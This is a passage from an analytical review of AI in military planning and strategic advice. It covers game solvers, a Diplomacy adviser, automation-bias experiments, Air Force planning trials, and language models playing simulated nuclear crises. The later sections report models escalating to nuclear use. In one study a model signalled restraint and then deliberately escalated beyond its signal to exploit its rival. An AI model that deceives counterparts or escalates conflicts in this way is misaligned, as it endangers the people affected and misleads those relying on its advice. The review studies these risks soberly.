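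LAMIR is still far from modelling a conflict whose rules nobody has written down. It handles only two players with opposed interests and isn't designed for games with chance events, such as cards dealt at random. It also needs a simulator to produce the game records it trains on, so it can do without the rules only during play. In games such as Stratego and Fog of War chess, the grouping can make the program lose track of what it knew earlier, and the proof that its search approaches an equilibrium no longer applies.

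A language model can also write the simulator. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a program plays a few games at random. A language model then turns the records of these games and a description of the rules into computer code, which an ordinary search method uses to choose moves. If the code is correct, more computing time brings the play closer to the best possible. The method needs sample games as well as written rules, and although planners can describe a crisis in words, they can't play out a few crises at random to check the description.

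### How far simulators can reach

Some of the researchers behind these programs expect them to be useful in defence. The US Department of Defense gave Tuomas Sandholm, who co-developed Libratus, Pluribus and Obscuro, a 2023 fellowship worth $3 million over five years. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows*, his work on large-scale game theory will help the department plan against intelligent adversaries at the strategic, operative and tactical levels. Sokota and colleagues think their methods make practical AI achievable for many strategic problems, but only those "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

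Accurate simulations are easiest to build for narrow military problems. Engineers can measure how far a radar sees and how often an interceptor hits, so a simulation of a battery defending an airfield can be reasonably accurate. But whether to blockade a port or reject an ultimatum depends on how a foreign leadership ranks its losses, what its allies will do and which options it has thought of, and a faster computer doesn't supply that information.

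Human planners have to guess the payoffs too. A program that starts from the same guesses may still find a better plan than they would, as ARMOR did when it replaced a fixed rota, but it can't tell that a guess is wrong. In Los Angeles, the researchers learned during ordinary police work that their first fare patrols were impractical, so they could correct the model and try again. A government that has misjudged what its enemy will fight for may find out only after it has acted.

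## How people use strategic advice from AI

A game-playing program carries out the moves it chooses, but an AI adviser recommends moves to a person, who may have different aims, misunderstand the recommendation or follow only part of it. A strategy that wins when a program plays it can therefore fail as advice.

In Diplomacy, an adviser may tell a player to attack a defended province with one army and support the attack with another. If the player likes the attack but wants to use the second army elsewhere, the first will attack alone and fail.

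A poker player might follow a program's advice except when it recommends a bluff, because betting on a worthless hand looks reckless. The player loses nothing by this until the opponent notices and starts folding to every bet. Each refusal looks sensible on its own, so a cautious person can easily spoil a strategy that depends on random choices.

### Cicero as an adviser

*Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) describes PHOLUS, an adviser built from Cicero. During a game of full-press Diplomacy, PHOLUS shows one player the orders Cicero would give and the messages it would send in that player's position. It recomputes this advice whenever the player sends a message.

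The team ran twelve games of about three hours, each with two to five people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The 41 human players included veterans, whom the team found through Diplomacy websites and tournaments, and novices from university clubs who had never played the game. On every turn, the software assigned each player at random to one of four settings:

- no advice
- message advice, which suggested whom to write to and what to say
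- move advice, which suggested a full set of orders
- both kinds of advice

Novices accepted far more of the advice than veterans did, and both groups preferred advice about moves:

| | Pieces of move advice | Accepted | Pieces of message advice | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

These rates probably understate how useful the advice was. Players often reworded a suggested message instead of accepting it, and veterans said the suggested orders often matched what they already had in mind. Novices did not copy the advice blindly. On average, 80 per cent of their orders agreed with it at the start of a turn, but that figure had dropped by 10 per cent by the end, after ten minutes of negotiation.

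Gu and colleagues then estimated how each setting affected how many supply centres a player gained or lost per turn, controlling for the player's country and experience and the stage of the game. Players did best with both kinds of advice, and move advice alone also helped slightly. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres a turn. Message advice alone was also associated with worse results, which fits the 2024 re-test, where Cicero was strong in its moves but not in its messages.

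Novices usually lose their centres quickly against experienced opponents. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one was eliminated, and the other four finished with more centres than they started with. Gu and colleagues conclude that advice can bring a beginner up to the level of a veteran.

The study is too small to establish this firmly. It covers 1,070 player turns, fewer than 270 for each setting, and turns in the same game are not independent. Losing 0.05 centres a turn adds up to less than one centre over a three-hour game, which has at most 18 turns. The settings also changed from turn to turn, so a player could use an idea from one turn's advice on the next turn, even if that turn came with none. No group of novices played a whole game unaided for comparison. Copies of Cicero won eight of the twelve games, and would have won about six if they and the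 humans had been equally good.

PHOLUS sometimes recommended orders that were hostile to a country the player wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice reflects Cicero's intentions instead of the player's. Cicero will drop a likely move for a small gain, which suits a program that plays for itself. But a player who wants to keep Italy's friendship for the next five turns needs the best orders that preserve it, and PHOLUS cannot take such a goal as input. In a survey, players similarly complained that the advice was short-sighted in complex positions because it overlooked how allies would work together.

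Sometimes the player's own idea was better than PHOLUS's advice. In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested pretending not to know about it. The player instead ignored Russia, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and kept the city.

ARMOR's schedules reflected the priorities of the airport's experts, as far as the experts could express them in numbers. PHOLUS has Diplomacy's scoring rule built in, but Gu and colleagues suggest letting players state broader goals, such as allying with Germany and defeating Austria first, and fitting the advice to those goals.

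### Trusting too much or too little

A Diplomacy player may have good reasons to reject advice, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether rejecting it was a mistake. Researchers who study how people rely on machines therefore prefer tasks with a known right answer. They distinguish *automation bias*, relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, from *algorithm aversion*, rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

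In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

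Respondents changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received advice from the AI, the chance of changing was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for people with some background in it, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. The advice was often right, so a changed answer was not always an error. These figures therefore measure how much people relied on the AI, and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much.

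*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible parts of the aircraft were enough to identify it, the public followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 18 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 21) and the cadets 8 per cent (4 to 12). The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but this description made little difference to the public.

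Kahn and colleagues think that military training and education about AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has more reason to defer to an adviser. The gap remains after allowing for practice scores, but the public took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

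The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the count appears to include everyone who kept their first answer, even when the advice agreed with it. The count includes 229 rejections by cadets, but the advice was right about half the time, so only about 260 of their trials can have involved correct advice. If all 229 had been real rejections, almost nine in ten of the cadets' first answers in those trials would have been wrong, although they had done well in practice.

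The American cruiser USS *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is better evidence that people can trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a milder case, in which a test pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

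More accurate advice does not remove the danger of trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. A planning aid that is wrong one time in fifty would give its users much less practice at catching mistakes, and an enemy might be able to cause one of those mistakes.

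### The trials at Nellis

Since 2024, a US Air Force unit at Nellis, near Las Vegas, has tested AI tools that help staff officers direct air operations. In a series of two-week trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), teams from several companies and one from the Air Force built the tools, and military staff solved the same kind of problem without them. In summer 2025 the task was to choose a weapon for each target. In September 2025 it was to write *courses of action*, outline plans for tasks such as striking a target or moving aircraft from a damaged base.

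| Trial | Measure | AI tools | Staff without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Time and number of plans | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in 16 minutes |
| Summer 2025 | Share of valid recommendations | 70% for one tool | Not published |
| September 2025 | Time | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| September 2025 | Share of viable plans | 97% for the best tool | 48% |

The first row corresponds to the "400 times faster" that Breaking Defense (2025) reported, with the tools producing more than one plan a second and the staff one every five minutes. The U.S. Department of War's official account of that trial, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reported that the tools were on a par with humans in accuracy, and that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Major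 General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the trials, was more cautious, telling The War Zone that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. For example, a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for clouds that would blind the sensor.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force report by Henley, gives the 97 and 48 per cent figures for the September trial. The comparison is lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against the staff's typical performance. The report does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans the judges rated.

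Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, listed further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under time pressure and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, which people forgot or misremembered under stress. The company behind the best tool had already reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

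Errors accumulate with each step. If each of the 13 steps were right 97 per cent of the time, and nobody caught the mistakes, all 13 would be right only about 67 per cent of the time. A trial in May 2026 linked three steps, using tools from different companies to identify objects, choose weapons and write courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one captain said the team could finish five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

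The 97 per cent score also does not measure strategy. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain that a viable plan is one that could work within limits such as the available fuel and forces. A Diplomacy player who gives only legal orders passes a similar test and can still lose badly. The score does not show how the plan would fare against an enemy who anticipated it, or whether it would escalate the conflict. Another official report, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund saying that a later trial in 2026 "focused on game theory". It describes ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, but mentions no solver and gives no accuracy figures.

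### Maven and Thunderforge

The US military already uses AI planning aids such as the Maven Smart System, supplied by the company Palantir, which combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite a Bloomberg report that the system helped US forces attack thousands of targets in the 2026 war against Iran by getting information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These claims are about speed and staffing, and don't show how many of the targets were the right ones or whether attacking them served the purpose of the war.

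NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in March 2025. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls the system's capabilities "state-of-the-art", but NCIA made the purchase and its announcement reports no test. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026. This means that it met the requirements of NATO's operational command and passed the security checks for classified networks, but this does not show that the system's users make better decisions. A NATO admiral, quoted by Janes while the system was still being installed, said "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

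Thunderforge is an American project aimed more directly at planning campaigns. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded the lead contract to Scale AI, whose partners include Microsoft and Anduril. The project is meant to provide the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe with AI agents that help draft plans and test them in simulated wars. The office and Scale AI both promised faster planning when they announced the project, but their announcements are evidence only of what the tools are meant to do.

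### Whether faster options help a commander decide

Supporters of these systems argue that speed gives a commander more choice. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could reach its target by several routes, each with different risks and needs for refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. Staff may have time to plan one or two routes, while a program can plan many and keep the alternatives available as the situation changes. Richards and Arrington add that headquarters could become smaller and more expert, and so easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect. They think AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave the part that coordinates it and takes responsibility for it largely intact. They warn that a small staff may struggle if it loses its network connection or a senior officer in a crisis.

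More options give a commander more choice only if someone can compare them. In the summer 2025 trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 recommendations for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, an officer would need five hours to review the recommendations for a single problem. In practice a program would have to rank them, and whoever wrote the ranking rule would have made part of the decision. As in the example of the port and the fuel depot, a wrong value in that rule could put the worst option at the top, and the commander could not tell from the list.

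In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that AI advice weakens what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what matters. Officers acquire this ability by making their own judgements over many years. The paper describes three ways AI advice weakens it: officers get used to deferring to the machine; if everyone uses similar systems, nobody notices what those systems miss; and political choices become hidden in the software, where commanders cannot see them or answer for them.

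The second point has some support from Go, where an attack that exploited a blind spot in KataGo kept working until the developers retrained KataGo. A military that used one system in all its headquarters would have the same blind spot in all of them. The third point resembles the problem with PHOLUS, where the players it advised could not see or change the goal behind the advice.

The evidence for the first point is weaker. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong. The aircraft experiments found that people accepted wrong advice far less often, about 18 per cent of the time for young members of the public and 8 per cent for the cadets, and the Diplomacy veterans rejected nearly all the advice they got. The figures are not strictly comparable, because accepted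 recommendations can include choices people would have made anyway. But they suggest that deference varies a great deal with the task and with how well people can do it themselves.

None of these experiments tests whether judgement erodes, which would take years to show. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, and nobody checked whether the Diplomacy novices played better or worse once they no longer had PHOLUS. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that officers write down the reasons for their decisions, practise challenging the AI's advice, and keep the ability to work without it. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to set up one headquarters as a testbed for AI-supported staff work. If its officers also planned regularly without the tools, researchers could compare their unaided plans with those of officers in ordinary headquarters and see whether their planning skills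 were declining.

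## Language models in simulated international crises

The trials at Nellis did not test whether an AI tool's plan might turn a limited clash into a larger war. To study that risk, researchers have language models play leaders or advisers in simulated crises and record how far the models escalate.

### How the experiments work

Most of these experiments are wargames, simulated conflicts in which the players' decisions determine what happens next. Researchers describe two or more states, their forces and a crisis, and tell a model to act as the leader of one state. On each turn the model picks from a list of actions, which may range from peace talks to nuclear attack. A program or another language model works out the consequences and describes the new situation to the players. The researchers then score how far each state escalated.

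Such a list is often called an escalation ladder, a term taken from the American strategist Herman Kahn, who in 1965 described a ladder with 44 rungs leading up to all-out nuclear war.

When a language model plays poker against a solver, its losses show how far it falls short of correct play. No such solver exists for a border crisis, and even afterwards experts may disagree about whether a threat was a mistake. An escalation score measures how forceful a model's choices were, not whether they were right, so a model that gave in to every demand would score very well.

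This line of research began in early 2024 with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played all eight states over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. A nuclear attack scored 60 points and a step such as opening peace talks scored −2, so thirty such steps would offset one nuclear attack. The researchers chose these weights, and different ones would have changed the totals.

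In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers, was the worst. The researchers warned against using such games to predict real events.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same simulated crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

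### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed simulation so far is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

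On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides acted at the same time. The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne also gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models did not see these numbers. The use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, began at 450.

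Payne added accidents to imitate the fog of war. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three rungs more extreme, and only the player who chose it knew the change was unintended.

Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a deadline. The table's win counts exclude each model's game against itself, but the last three columns include it.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more (strategic nuclear threat) | Reached all-out nuclear war |
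|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour differed the most between games with and without deadlines. Without a deadline, it rarely went as far as 450 and lost every game against another model, but with one it reached 450 every time and usually won. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only about a 3 per cent chance of all six of its wins falling in the deadline games. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended crises would have judged it very restrained.

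Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude matched its signal 84 per cent of the time when its action was below 200 on the escalation ladder, but when its action was between 200 and 500, it went further than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Before one such jump, Claude wrote that its rival probably expected continued restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit this (Payne, 2026, *Shall we play a game?*).

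Payne counts these mismatches between signal and action as deception, but a player saw the opponent's signal only on the next turn, when it could also see the action. A false signal could therefore mislead the opponent only about the sender's later behavior, not about the move it accompanied. This makes the game a weaker test of lying than Diplomacy, in which a promise reaches the other player before orders are due.

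Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. That figure counts every game with an action at 450 or above on the escalation scale. This includes the strategic nuclear threat at 850, which involves no launch, so actual use may have been somewhat rarer. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after an action at the nuclear level, which includes signalling, and only 18 per cent of the time after an action at 450 or above.

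No model made a concession in any of the 21 games, although eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation.

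The rules of Payne's game may be a simpler explanation for the models' refusal to concede. On each turn, the side that had chosen the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession gave territory to the opponent and gained nothing in return. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba. Payne's game didn't allow such a trade, so it can't show whether the models refused to concede because of their training or because conceding was a bad move in this game.

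### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the lead contractor for the Thunderforge planning project, tested models with single questions instead of long games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 cover three decisions, with 25 scenarios each: whether to join an arms control agreement, how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

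The researchers put different real countries into the same scenario and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time, giving about 380,000 responses.

The escalation questions had five possible answers: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of responses that chose one of the two nuclear answers ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7). Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

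A model's record on escalation predicted its other answers poorly. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" more often than any other model and also chose nuclear use most often. All eight models almost always answered no when asked whether to build nuclear weapons.

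The same model often gave different answers to the same question. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be quite different.

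Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the wording. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference isn't necessarily bias, because states have different nuclear policies. In a review of 136 responses, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

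To test the effect of wording, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The changes for the other five models were not statistically significant.

The benchmark has no answers from human experts, so it can't show whether 10 or 31 per cent is too high. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) warns against treating the results as a ranking of models' fitness to give nuclear advice.

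The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects, so it provides a standard for some decisions where strategy does not. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models and counted the civilian targets they chose. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. A score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Higher numbers are clearly worse here, though the casualty score depends on the values Drinkall assigned to each target.

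### How much depends on the set-up

GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions, but it reached 450 or more in every deadline game of Payne's simulation. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark figure counts answers and Payne's counts whole games. The deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average, and a player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about one game in five. Most of the gap still comes from differences in set-up, such as the opponent, the deadline and the rule that rewarded the higher rung.

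In 2025, Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* repeated part of the Rivera study with a single small model, Mistral-7B. It varied the model's temperature, which controls how random the output is, and added short instructions to the prompt. Each version ran ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score per state | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
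| About 50 words of advice from research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without changes, the eight states together took about six nuclear actions over the ten simulations, but they took none with the instruction to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users without technical training can reduce the danger at no cost.

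The experiment shows that this model is easy to steer, which is only partly reassuring. Telling a model to think about de-escalation is close to telling it what to answer, and other wording could push it toward escalation, as the benchmark's added sentences did with three larger models. The researchers consider a small model with little safety training a hard test, but a small model may also be easier to influence. They did not measure whether the states achieved their goals, so some of the improvement could come from states that gave up too much.

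League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that a change in the players' goals had a large effect in the other direction. Their game put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over a disputed border. The models could describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The researchers tried three versions:

1. Both players set their own goals. They avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations.
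2. Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The game then led to nuclear use.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives, not the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its freely worded moves, so they say they can't tell which difference mattered. In War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead argued that models escalate because they learned from texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, with relatively little reasoning about de-escalation.

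Both explanations could be true, since a model may know many arguments for escalation but use them only when the task calls for winning. Even if objectives matter most, a real adviser could still recommend escalation. A government in a border dispute would probably tell its adviser that it wants to settle the dispute on its own terms. The government would also often face a deadline, the condition under which GPT-5.2 became aggressive.

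### Whether such games should inform policy

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Their main concern is that the same kind of system writes both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. They name five ways such games fail, and other studies help illustrate them.

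- **Decision laundering.** A choice gains authority because it appears to come out of a simulation. An office that already favoured a hard line could give one side an explicit objective, as League and Dawson did, and present the resulting escalation as a discovery.
- **Adjudication opacity.** Nobody can tell why the referee ruled as it did. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had language models referee 378 actions from nine games while keeping the dice rolls fixed. When a model set the difficulty of each action freely, running the same model again reversed 14 to 16 per cent of the outcomes. When it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, 3 to 6 per cent changed.
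- **Role collapse.** Roles that should be independent merge. In the Rivera study, a single model played all eight states, so the "enemies" shared the same habits and blind spots.
- **Escalation through adjudication.** The referee raises the stakes instead of the players, for instance by describing an ambiguous naval manoeuvre as an attack.
- **Failure of strategic imagination.** The game leaves out moves that a real opponent might think of. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions and propose something else. The models mostly combined the existing options or attached conditions to them.

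Epstein's results also show that an overall figure can hide changes to individual outcomes. A panel of four language models changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the rulebook alone would have given, but many of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successful actions differed by only eight. One published conclusion of the exercise rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time Epstein reran a referee. The study does not establish which rulings were right.

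Others see value in using models to explore how crises escalate. Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, far more than researchers could run with human players, and so test how stable a deterrence arrangement or an alliance is. He says this depends on finding out where the models' reasoning matches that of humans. League and Dawson argue that AI systems will probably inform national security decisions at every level, so wargames need to include them to test how those decisions would go. They add that wargames with human players are an imperfect standard, because they usually run only a few times and push players towards action. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, expects humans to keep the final say over nuclear weapons in most cases and wants to know where AI advice could mislead them.

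Matlin and Riedl recommend wargames as stress tests for models that may influence decisions, and League and Dawson want the same. They disagree with Payne mainly about whether the games can teach anything about crises between people. Panda and Reddie argue that treating games played only by models as wargames is a category error, because wargames are meant to study how humans think. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) adds that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how strange individual people are.

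### Evidence about a model and evidence about a war

A single simulation in which a model recommends using nuclear weapons disproves a supplier's claim that it never does. Showing that a dangerous answer is rare takes many more runs. If a model recommends a nuclear strike in one consultation out of a hundred, five runs of the same question would miss this 95 per cent of the time, and testers would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can also use simulations to compare two versions of a model, or to find out whether a deadline or a stated objective changes its advice, as long as they keep everything else the same.

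These simulations don't show how likely a real crisis is to end in nuclear war. The 95 per cent in Payne's study is a rate for three models under his rules, and changing the reward for the higher rung could change it greatly. Researchers can't check the rate against history because, as Payne notes, no crisis between great powers has led to nuclear use. Poker researchers could improve their programs by playing more hands, but running more simulated crises would only measure more precisely how the same models behave in the same invented world.

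The models in these studies also either commanded a state themselves or answered a question that no leader had asked, so the studies don't show how leaders would use their advice. A cautious leader might ignore a nuclear threat that appeared in one answer out of five, but a leader under pressure might adopt it. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to put the same scenarios to human experts and to examine how people and models decide together. Giving some officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis, and leaving others to decide alone, would measure the effect of the advice directly.
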